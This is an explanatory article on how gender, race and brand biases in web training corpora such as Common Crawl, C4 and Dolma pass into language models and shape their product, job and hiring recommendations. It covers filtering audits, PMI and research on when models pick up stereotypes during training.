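# How gender, race and brand biases in training data shape what language models recommend

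## Recommendations, training text and three kinds of bias

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask chatbots that run on these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which product to buy, which film to watch or which job to apply for, and employers can ask them to sort applicants. The models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Some brands appear there far more often than others, and writers link gender and race to particular traits, jobs and tastes. These patterns can carry over into the models' advice. Many people seek such advice. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026), published the week of Black Friday, reported a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend.

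One of the sample requests in OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) is "I need a gift for my four year old niece who loves art." The word "niece" marks the child as a girl, and a chatbot that suggests a bead kit for her might have suggested an easel for a nephew with the same taste. The request does not mention race, but the shopper's name, phrasing or earlier conversations may hint at it, which could change which dolls or picture books the chatbot suggests. Brand bias can affect the answer without any hint about a person. The shopper did not ask for a particular brand, but the chatbot may well name one, and it may recommend Crayola more readily than equally good crayons from a small workshop.

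### How a language model is made

Developers start with a training corpus, the text from which the model learns. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources for the company's data: the public internet, partner organisations, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the model learned from more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some of it written by earlier OpenAI models.

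Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model is given the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token. OpenAI uses the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". An untrained model fills the gap more or less at random. After each attempt, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the large set of numbers inside it, to make good continuations more probable. After many sentences, the model gives "right", "around" and "back" high probabilities. Nobody has to write a rule about turning, or a rule that nurses are women or that crayons are Crayola. If those words often appear together in the corpus, a model that predicts the corpus well will predict them together. This learned tendency to predict one word or idea near another is called an association.

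A pretrained model continues text, so given the request about the niece, it might just write more of the forum post. Post-training, a later round of training on examples and ratings, teaches it to answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute pretrained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and added a shorter stage on long documents. In post-training, the model first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally received rewards for good answers of its own. For the larger version, the stages before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. Post-training nevertheless shapes how the assistant addresses a user, so its length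 doesn't indicate how much it influences recommendations.

What the finished model can say from training alone, without web search or supplied documents, is its memory. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, an audit of brand recommendations, use the fuller term "parametric memory", because it resides in the parameters. It does not work like an archive. OpenAI explains that its models keep patterns and no copies of the texts, which describes the usual case, although Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, cite earlier work that recovered training examples from model outputs. A model can therefore name a brand because it occurs on thousands of pages, without there being any one page on which the suggestion rests. (ChatGPT also has a feature with the name Memory, which keeps details about the user. That is a different thing.)

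### Four ways of recommending

When a shopper asks a chatbot without web access for a recommendation, the model produces the names that training has made probable after such a question. A brand that rarely appears in the training text is unlikely to come up, however good its products are.

Ranking is a different task, in which a shop gives the model five product descriptions, or an employer gives it fifty CVs, and asks it to put them in order. The prompt includes every candidate, even those absent from the training data. But a product's or person's name can still trigger associations that move it up or down the list, even when the descriptions are equal.

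Many chatbots also search the web and write an answer from some of the pages they find. This brings in sellers and prices that are too new or too obscure for the model to have learned about in training. But what the model learned in training still affects its recommendations. Monaco and colleagues point out that a model writes its first search query before it has received any results, so the query can include a brand that the model already associates with the product. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT considers, among other things, data from merchants and other outside providers, and responses that the model generated before it considered any new search results.

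An AI agent does more than recommend products. It compares offers, chooses one for the user and may pay for it. Some retailers accept agents as customers and others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). A shopper who delegates a purchase may never see the alternatives they could have chosen from a list of recommendations. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, argue that agents will determine which organisations are considered at all, and that slight differences in model behaviour can then become systematic economic advantages.

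Commercial products mix these ways of recommending, often within one conversation. A skew measured in one may not appear in the others, so it matters which one an experiment used.

### What counts as a bias

A bias in recommendations is a systematic deviation from a stated baseline, which is the distribution of recommendations used for comparison. This definition is more useful for recommendations than the everyday sense of "bias", which suggests prejudice.

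The word "systematic" is needed because chatbots are partly random. As OpenAI notes, the same question can yield different answers, so one pink bead kit doesn't prove a skew. The skew has to persist over many repetitions and, ideally, many wordings. The baseline matters just as much. Suppose a chatbot names one crayon maker per answer, and names Crayola in 60 answers out of 100. If the baseline is market share and Crayola has 60% of the market, there is no skew. If the baseline is an equal chance for each of ten comparable makers, Crayola is named six times as often as the baseline. For gender and race, the usual comparison is a swap test, which compares the answers to two requests that are identical except for one detail, such as "nephew" instead of "niece". Whether a skew is wrong depends on whether the baseline suits the purpose.

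It also leaves open what kind of harm a skew does. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and objected that many did not explain which system behaviours were harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. They sorted the papers using an older distinction between representational and allocational harms. A system does representational harm when it demeans a group's members, stereotypes them or fails to recognise that they exist. (A stereotype is a trait, role or taste that people ascribe to someone because of their group.) It does allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly. A chatbot that describes girls as fond of princesses does representational harm. If it steers women towards worse-paid jobs than it suggests to equally qualified men, the harm is allocational,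 even if everything it writes about women is flattering.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds quality of service as another dimension of bias and treats unequal allocation as a direct consequence of skewed representation. The connection seems less direct than that. Blodgett and colleagues found 30 papers that gave allocational harm as a motive but only four that proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it, so most authors had assumed the connection. Either problem can occur without the other. A model may have absorbed a stereotype about women engineers and still rank two CVs equally, and a small crayon maker can lose sales because a model habitually recommends other brands, even if nothing negative has been written about it. Blodgett and colleagues also insist that a demeaning picture is harmful in itself, even if nobody loses a job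 because of it.

### Who bears it

Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, divides the parties to a recommendation into the consumers who receive it, the providers who supply or back the recommended items, and the platform that brings them together. He wrote about conventional recommender systems, which learn from clicks and ratings, but the division also applies to chatbots.

Gender and race bias mainly concern the person whom the model advises or judges. For example, a shopper gets a narrower choice of products for a niece, or a jobseeker hears about a lower-paid job. In hiring, the affected person may be a consumer who asks the model for career advice, or one of the items being recommended when an employer asks it to rank applicants.

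Brand bias mainly affects sellers, who may be left off the list of recommendations. Monaco and colleagues distinguish two forms. Brand popularity bias is a tendency to recommend widely known brands more often than less known ones. Brand familiarity bias is a tendency to rank a brand familiar to the model above an unknown brand with the same product description. Researchers can detect popularity bias by counting brand names in answers. To detect familiarity bias, they have to keep the description constant and change only the name, because a famous brand may also have the better product.

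Race bias can also harm sellers and employers. Burke's examples include job openings at minority-owned businesses, which a fair system would recommend to the best candidates as often as openings at white-owned ones. Brand bias also harms shoppers whenever the chatbot passes over a cheaper or better product. Anti-discrimination statutes cover employment and housing, but Burke observes that giving new sellers a fair share of recommendations on a marketplace such as Etsy may have no basis in law and rest only on the platform's business model. According to Rienecker and colleagues, research on bias in language models has mostly dealt with social categories such as gender and race, and much less with brands.

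### From text to effect

The same causal chain can explain all three biases. It begins with a pattern in the training text. For example, "girl" may often occur near "princess", or one brand of crayons may have far more exposure (the number of times a name and its variants occur in the corpus) than its rivals. The model learns a corresponding association during pretraining, and a cue in a later request activates it. For gender or race, the cue can be a word, a first name or a dialect, and it may concern the person who writes (the aunt) or the person written about (the niece). For a brand, the product category is enough. The association then shifts the recommendation. When somebody acts on that recommendation, the child gets the beads, the workshop misses a sale, or an applicant gets no interview. Rienecker and colleagues add that such outcomes can feed back into later training.

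Each step needs its own evidence. An association may never affect a recommendation because no request involves it, and a skewed list has little effect on a shopper who ignores it. A skewed list also doesn't show that the bias came from the training text, because at least three other causes can produce the same list.

Post-training can also change what a model recommends. If the people who rate answers prefer household names, the model can learn to offer them regardless of what the corpus contained. Ratings can also teach it to avoid mentioning race while leaving its racial associations in place. *Represented but misread* (2026) shows how researchers can look for such changes. The study compares six pretrained models with their post-trained versions. For three of the six, it also uses copies that the developers saved after each stage to identify which stage introduced a shift.

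The design of the product around the model also shapes recommendations. Operators usually place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. *Position is Power* (2025) examines whether information about a person's group has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's own message. ChatGPT's product choices also depend on OpenAI's policies, what the service has stored about the user, and merchant data. OpenAI has already integrated product data from merchants on the sales platform Shopify, and other merchants can apply to send their own feed. A crayon workshop might be missing from the answer simply because OpenAI never received its product data.

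The retrieved pages could also explain a bias that appears to come from training data. If every gift guide on the web lists the same five brands, a chatbot that summarises the guides accurately will list them too, even if the model has no bias towards them.

Researchers can rule out some of these causes by switching off web search, or by querying the model directly to bypass the chatbot's standing instructions. But to trace a skew to the training text, they need to know what that text was. Islam and Zaman checked the documentation of 41 model releases and found that only three met their criterion for disclosing which subject areas the corpus covered. Olmo 3 is unusually open, since its developers published the training data for every stage. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

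## What the training text says about people and brands, and what it leaves out

Common Crawl, the one public dataset that OpenAI names for GPT-6 Astra, is also the main source of most open corpora that researchers have audited. A non-profit organisation of the same name collects it with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The archive holds more than 300 billion pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Common Crawl notes that third parties typically filter and process the data before training a model on it. They select languages, discard pages that look low-quality or offensive, remove duplicates and mix the rest with other sources. Each step changes which people and products the model learns about.

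### What the crawler finds

*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) reports that Common Crawl publishes a new archive about once a month, each with roughly two to three billion web addresses. The crawler does not log in to sites, so much of social media is missing. It also skips pages that site owners have closed to crawlers, and it limits the load on each server. Common Crawl warns that, for these reasons, highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented. These probably include the largest online shops.

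English is by far the most common language in the March 2026 crawl, at 41.06%, according to *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' language skills. German makes up 5.98%, Arabic 0.65%, and Fijian and Dzongkha (the national language of Bhutan) 0.0001% each. Across the languages tested, translation quality rose with the logarithm of a language's share, with a correlation of 0.86. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports similar page shares and compares them with shares of speakers. English and German are overrepresented, English with 42.1% of the pages and 18.5% of the speakers, and German with 5.7% and 1.6%. Chinese has 5.6% of the pages and 14.3% of the speakers, and Arabic 0.7% and 4.1%.

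The skew toward English comes mainly from who publishes online, rather than from the crawler. W3Techs (2026), which surveys web technology, found English on 49.7% of the websites whose language it could determine. Since October 2024, Common Crawl has tried to counter the skew by asking volunteers for web addresses in other languages. Vaughan, an engineer there, counted over 4,700 additions from 67 people. That is a small number compared with two billion pages, but each address gives the crawler a new place to start.

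The text's country of origin is harder to establish, because the crawl does not record where authors live. Common Crawl publishes the closest official figures, which count pages by the ending of their web address. In 2026, European endings such as .de account for 29.70% of pages, Asian ones for 8.89%, South American ones for 2.97% and African ones for 0.61%. Another 44.95% end in .com or .net, which don't indicate a country. The crawl has become less concentrated since 2014, when .com and .net made up 76.45% of pages and European endings made up less than 5%.

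The standard figure for server location comes from an older paper, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). It estimated that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages in C4, a cleaned English corpus made from the April 2019 crawl. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, which is less than 2% of the corpus. *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025) mistakenly gives 3.4% as India's share of the whole corpus. Server location is only a rough guide to where a page comes from, because a shop in Mumbai can rent a server in Virginia.

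### From web page to clean English

A saved page contains menus, copyright notices and code, so the makers of a corpus first extract the running text. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) explains that the makers of RefinedWeb and FineWeb, two large open corpora, ran a dedicated program on each page's source code, while C4's makers started from plain text that Common Crawl had already extracted. Crude rules then remove unwanted text that remains. C4's rules drop every line that lacks closing punctuation or has fewer than three words, and every page with fewer than five sentences.

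Such rules probably remove a large share of shop pages. A catalogue page listing forty product names and prices has almost no full sentences, while a blog post on the ten best crayons passes easily. If so, cleaning shifts the training text away from sites that sell products and towards sites that discuss them.

The next step is language selection. The makers of C4 kept a page only if an automatic detector gave it at least a 99% probability of being English. This step is meant to remove other languages, but it can also remove English dialects. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) audited 12 open corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web texts in this variety and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely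 to discard the texts in African American Language.

Few such texts reach the corpora. Deas and colleagues estimate that they make up 0.12% of documents in Dolma, 0.07% in C4, 0.03% in FineWeb and about 0.01% in DCLM, another widely used web corpus. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, the share is 0.0009%. These estimates may be too high. They come from a classifier developed on tweets, and when native speakers checked a sample of the C4 texts it selected, they found features of the variety in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

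### Quality filters and the people they remove

A quality filter usually compares each page with a sample of writing that its makers trust, and keeps the pages that resemble it. The sample is often Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times. This filtering can penalise local content in minority languages. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that its filter, modelled on Somali Wikipedia, gives lower scores to news with many Somali names.

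Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from the August 2024 crawl and linked the names to Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata. They call people "post-colonial" if they come from formerly colonised countries or belong to minorities such as African Americans.

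| Mentions removed by | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's list of banned words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters against harmful text systematically make women's underrepresentation worse. The direction is clear, but the effect is small. Women account for about 21% of mentions before filtering, and filtering by banned words lowers that share by roughly a third of a percentage point. The OpenWebText filter raises it to about 25%. Most of the imbalance therefore exists before filtering. It comes either from the web or from the method, which recognises only people with a Wikipedia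 entry, most of whom are men.

The kind of text that filters remove may matter more than the amount. Among Western women, the harm filters most often removed text about pornographic actors, although this was not one of the most common occupations in the unfiltered text. Removing those pages leaves fewer women in the corpus, but it also makes the corpus's portrayal of women less sexualised.

### Offensive pages

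The makers of the C4 corpus removed every page that contained any word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with a version made without the blocklist and found that the list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Only 31% of the removed pages they sampled were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics, and pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed.

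Deas and colleagues repeated the comparison four years later. By their count, the blocklist cuts African American Language documents by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, and the whole corpus by less than 8%. The two audits used the same dialect classifier, so they are not independent evidence, but no later result contradicts them.

More recent corpora often use classifiers that judge a whole passage. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, uses two that the Dolma team trained on a collection of toxic online comments. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested Dolma's classifier, C4's blocklist and two other filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist flagged 61.4% of those about women and 47.3% of those about men. It flagged 76.8% of those about transgender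 people, 48.5% of those about cisgender people and 99.3% of those about Central Americans. These percentages are high partly because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they do not show how much of all text about women the blocklist would remove.

The four filters also differed greatly. Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1% of the Central American sentences. The large gaps for women and transgender people also come from the old blocklist and from the separate programs that screen a finished chatbot's conversations. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. This suggests that the filters remove far too much, but two people are a small panel, and many of the sentences were deliberately chosen because the systems disagreed on them.

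Advertising, by contrast, gets through the filters easily. Stranisci and colleagues give the example of a sales text for cannabis gummies that named brands and that none of the four filters caught. The filters look for slurs, abuse and sexual words, which marketing copy usually doesn't contain.

### Duplicates and mixtures

The web contains many copies of the same text. The Common Pile treats two documents as duplicates if more than 90% of their 20-token sequences match, and keeps only one. This should remove all but one copy of a manufacturer's description that a hundred shops have pasted onto their pages. But a hundred reviews of the product in different words would all remain, so removing duplicates reduces repeated text much more than repeated brand names.

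Finally, the developers decide how much of each source to use in training. For GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, Dodge and colleagues list about 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% pages chosen through Reddit links, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. A small source can thus have far more influence than its size on the web would suggest, and weighting Reddit's links heavily favours the topics Reddit's users like to discuss. According to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), Dolma combines web pages with books, code, academic papers, forums and social media.

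Developers also choose how much of each language to include. Meta trained Llama 2 on text that was 89.7% English, more than twice the share in Common Crawl. *Apertus* (2025) describes a different policy for an open multilingual model from Switzerland. The model's developers kept only the best 10% or 33% of documents in 20 large languages, including Russian, Chinese and German, but sampled smaller languages at random.

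### How the remaining text portrays people

Dodge and colleagues also studied bias about ethnic groups in C4. They first put 294,000 questions to a model pretrained on C4. Each question described two people of different ethnicities and asked, for example, which was a bad driver. The model favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab" more than almost any other ethnicity. They then counted emotionally charged words in C4 paragraphs that contained either term. These words were positive 73.2% of the time near "Jewish" and 65.7% of the time near "Arab". The gap of 7.5 percentage points shrank to 4.5 in New York Times articles and vanished in Al Jazeera articles.

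This was early evidence that a model's bias can match a measurable pattern in its training text, and that the pattern depends on the choice of sources. The evidence was a correlation for two terms, and the authors say they had not shown a causal link. Counts of nearby words also cannot distinguish hostility towards Arabs from sympathetic reports about a war.

Deas and colleagues asked whether training text sounds like the people it seems to represent. About 12% of the C4 documents that their classifier identified as African American Language overlapped with hip hop lyrics. Native speakers thought that 51% of the texts with features of African American Language were probably not written by a native speaker, and that most of those did not seem to be written by a human. Some texts came from companies' social media accounts that imitated Black speech to sell things, with lines such as "Ball out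 by clicking the link below", so a model can learn advertisers' imitations as if they were how Black people talk.

The audit's most quoted result, that raters judged about a quarter of the texts to reinforce stereotypes, is weaker because the raters agreed with one another no more than they would have by chance. They agreed much more on whether a native speaker had written a text.

### Why the same brands recur

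A well-known product gets written about in many places. Shops name it on their product pages. Reviewers compare newcomers with it, so even an article about a rival may mention it. Affiliate sites earn a commission when readers buy through their links, so they have a reason to write about products that many people already search for. Journalists prefer companies that readers recognise, and forum users ask about things they own. It is therefore likely that a few names dominate the text about each product category, though this is an inference from how these sites work and make money.

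Even a perfect count would measure how much people write about a brand, which can differ widely from its sales or quality. A supermarket's own crayons may sell very well even if nobody blogs about them. Recalls and lawsuits increase a brand's exposure just as praise does. A corpus can also mention brands whose companies have since closed, because much of its text is old. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92% of C4's pages dated from 2011 to 2019 and that some were up to twenty years old when the crawler collected them. Brands such as Apple, Gap and Target are also hard to count because a simple search finds the ordinary words "apple", "gap" and "target" too.

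There is little direct evidence on shops and brands in the training text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* lists ebay.com among the most frequent domains in Common Crawl as of December 2025, along with Blogspot, Wikipedia and WordPress. *WebMall* (2025), a test for shopping agents, takes its products from the October 2024 crawl, which contains offers from thousands of online shops. The raw crawl therefore contains many shopping pages, but neither source shows how many remain after filtering or which brands they name. eBay's pages also come from sellers of every size.

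Researchers have counted how often training text mentions about 2,000 selected entities, but no one seems to have published a count of brand names or shopping sites across a whole open corpus. The claim that training text overrepresents big consumer brands is therefore mostly an inference from the structure of the web and from models' outputs.

Someone could run much of that census now. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* provides a short query that counts the pages from each site in the April 2026 crawl. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched a list of state media outlets against the English part of FineWeb, a filtered corpus, and found them on 0.2% to 0.5% of pages in crawls from 2013 to 2020. A list of shops would work equally well. For brands in the news, *Infini-News* (2026) offers a searchable collection of 1.36 billion articles from Common Crawl, 507 million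 of them in English.

### What outsiders can check

All of these methods need a publicly available corpus. The makers of C4, Dolma, FineWeb and the Common Pile have published theirs, so audits often use them. Most companies with leading commercial models have not. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and saw a trend towards secrecy. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not mention any filtering of harmful text, and Google's report on Gemma covered it in a few general sentences. Even basic proportions can be missing. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), a test of models' knowledge about nine countries, gave the share of English in Llama 2's training data but found no public breakdown for GPT-4 or Mistral.

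Outsiders therefore cannot compare a commercial model's training text before and after filtering to see whose pages the filters removed, or learn how heavily the developer weighted forums, news and shops. They also cannot tell whether text from partner organisations mentions some brands more than the open web does. Deas and colleagues included corpora whose makers had tried to imitate commercial ones, which is a sensible substitute, but outsiders cannot verify the resemblance. If GPT-6 Astra keeps recommending Crayola, a researcher can count how often the name appears in Dolma but not in the text that trained the model, which only OpenAI can search.

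## How stereotypes pass from the text into the model

A language model learns the patterns in its training text by predicting the next token. After each prediction, the training procedure penalises the model, usually by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 1 for a probability of one half and 3 for a probability of one eighth.

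The best way for a model to lower its total penalty over trillions of tokens is to use the preceding words as clues to the next one. After "bucket and", the next word is probably "spade". If people in the corpus usually refer to nurses as "she", then the next pronoun in a sentence about a nurse is probably "she". The penalty works the same way whether a clue rests on grammar, a fact or a stereotype.

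### Measuring which words go together

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

P(x) is the share of text windows (short stretches of text) that contain the word x, P(y) is the share that contain the word y, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both.

In a constructed example, a corpus has 1,000,000 windows. "Nurse" occurs in 1,000 of them and "she" in 20,000, or 2%. If the two words were unrelated, "she" would occur in 2% of the nurse windows, or 20. It occurs in 100, five times as many, so the PMI is log₂ 5 = 2.32. "He" occurs in 40,000 windows, so it would be expected in 40 of the nurse windows. It occurs in only 20, half as many, so the PMI is log₂ 0.5 = −1. A PMI of 0 means no association, and each additional point doubles the ratio of actual to expected co-occurrences.

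PMI separates association from frequency, so it still associates "nurse" with "she" even though "he" is twice as common in this corpus. But it ignores meaning, and counts "The nurse phoned her husband, and he came at once" as a link between "nurse" and "he". PMI is also unreliable for rare words, because a single chance co-occurrence can produce a high value.

Training rewards a language model for learning the same regularities that PMI measures, though the model doesn't calculate PMI and uses far more context than pairs of words. Researchers knew before chatbots arrived that learning such regularities could teach a program stereotypes. They studied word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words and that a program learns from the words' usual neighbours. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2016) takes its title from its best-known example.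 A year later, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) reported that embeddings contain associations like those that psychologists find in people using the Implicit Association Test. In that test, people sort words into pairs of categories, and a faster response suggests a stronger association.

### Why the output can be more one-sided than the text

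Suppose no window in the example contains both pronouns. Then 120 nurse windows contain a pronoun, and in 100 of them, or 83%, it is "she". Training rewards a model for matching this figure, not for exaggerating it. The average penalty per pronoun is 0.65 points for a model that gives "she" a probability of 83%, 1 point for one that splits the probability evenly, and 1.12 points for one that gives "she" 99%. The last penalty is the highest because the model receives a large penalty for each of the 20 cases of "he".

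The exaggeration can arise after training, when the model writes. If the software always picks the most likely word, a 100-to-20 split in favour of "she" for nurses in the training text becomes 100% "she" in the output. Most chatbots draw words at random according to their probabilities, and operators can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it has learned. Lower temperatures favour the more likely words. At 0.7, odds of 5 to 1 become about 10 to 1, and "she" rises from 83% to 91%. The same arithmetic applies to brands. A chatbot that always picks the most likely name will recommend the same crayons to everyone, even if the model gives a rival brand a probability of 40%.

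### When a model acquires stereotypes

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the timing so far, tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Most came from OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and Pythia, another family of open models.

The tests consist of sentence pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length. A model without a preference should score about 50%. The pairs come from two collections, CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 pairs and StereoSet with 2,106.

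The smallest OLMo 2 model, with one billion parameters, acquired most of its measured bias early in pretraining. Almost nine tenths of the rise in its score on the CrowS-Pairs bias benchmark came in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pretraining. The score was 46.1% before training, 54.9% after 10,000 steps and 58.1% after 130,000. It reached 59.7% by the end of pretraining, after 1.9 million steps, and was the same after post-training.

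The share of sentence pairs in which the model favors the stereotype is less informative than the rise in that share during pretraining. Before training, the share was already 57% for gender but only 21% for religion. The model had learned nothing at that point, so these starting values must come from the wording of the sentences. Over pretraining, the share rose to 65% for gender and from 53% to 59% for race.

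Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes early because stereotypes are frequent word combinations, which a model learns along with the rest of the language. To test this, they sampled the text on which OLMo 2 and Pythia had trained and used pointwise mutual information (PMI), with a window of 40 words on either side, to measure how strongly words were associated. For each sentence pair, they calculated the group word's ("Italy") association with the stereotyped word ("lazy") and subtracted its association with the alternative ("diligent"). They then checked whether the models showed a stronger preference on pairs with a larger difference, after allowing for word frequency and sentence length.

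This correlation was absent at the start of training but consistently present from step 2,000 on, in both model families and on both tests. Post-training largely preserved it. It also held for most types of bias separately, so gender alone did not produce it.

The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The tests also don't require the model to give advice. A model may assign a higher probability to the sentence about lazy Italians and still recommend Italian hotels as readily as others. The researchers tried a question-and-answer test, but the early checkpoints often chose an answer by its letter rather than its content.

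### Correlation and cause

A correlation between word pairs in the training text and stereotypes in the model does not prove that the pairs cause the stereotypes. Pages that contain both "nurse" and "she" may also describe nurses in stereotyped ways, and the model may learn from those descriptions. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the word pairs, keep the rest of the text the same and train the model again.

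*Pythia* (2023) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which masculine and feminine pronouns were swapped in the last 7% or 21% of the Pythia models' training text. Measured gender bias fell in models of every size, most clearly in the larger ones, which had started out more biased.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a more precise change to OLMo 2's training data. To measure bias, they gave the model sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked whom the pronoun meant. A model is biased if it answers correctly more often when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the profession. They selected professions for which the model showed this bias, found the documents mentioning them in a short stretch of the pretraining data, and replaced every stereotypical pronoun in those documents with its opposite.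 Then they repeated that stretch of training three times with the altered text and compared the results with repeats on the original text. The bias shrank for both stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions, in models with one and seven billion parameters.

This is good evidence that word pairs cause some of the bias, though probably not all of it. In a parallel experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues removed the documents in which both halves of a fact occurred, such as "France" and "Paris", from the stretch of text just before the model learned it. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a program that always gives the most common answer. The model failed to learn the facts only when the researchers removed every document that mentioned either half. When only the documents with both halves were missing, it may have drawn on earlier text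 or on indirect links. The result also matters for brands, since "Crayola makes crayons" is a fact of the same form.

Changes to the whole mixture of sources have much less predictable effects. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data. Overall scores on CrowS-Pairs ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender score closer to 50% on both tests, but it raised the race score on one test and lowered it on the other. Keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the overall CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

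Some of these differences may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten versions of a smaller Pythia model that were trained on the same corpus and differed only in their random seeds, which determine the model's initial numbers and the order of the training text. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. Their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points, though that category has only 72 pairs, so a few sentences can change the score a lot. The comparison of the 25 data mixtures used only one seed for each, so a difference of two or three points between two mixtures is weak evidence about the data. The lowest score is harder to attribute to chance. It came from a model trained on only the 3% of a corpus that a classifier for educational text ranked highest, while the model trained on the unfiltered version of that corpus scored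 59.2%.

The same text can also produce different degrees of bias depending on the training task. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares models trained on the same text either to predict the next word, as chatbots do, or to fill in gaps in sentences. The gap-filling models chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often, although male pronouns remained common in both groups.

The causal evidence is strongest for gender, in small models and in tests of pronouns. The retraining experiments on bias did not alter text about race or measure recommendations. For race, the evidence that models learn stereotypes from text is mainly correlational.

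### Occupations in the text, the workforce and the output

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied gender bias across 220 occupations. They took up to 100,000 documents per occupation from Dolma, the open corpus used to train the first OLMo model, and counted male and female words in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. In most occupations, women's share was lower in the text than in US labour statistics, so the corpus did not simply reflect who does which job.

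The researchers then had three versions of the model write more than three million texts about people in these occupations, from openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber". The first version had completed only pretraining. The second had also been trained on example answers, and the third on both example answers and pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how far the shares of male and female words were from an even split. A value of 0 means equal shares, and 0.5 means only one gender occurred.

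| Occupations | Training text | After pretraining | After example answers | After answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Administrative support | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average of all | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

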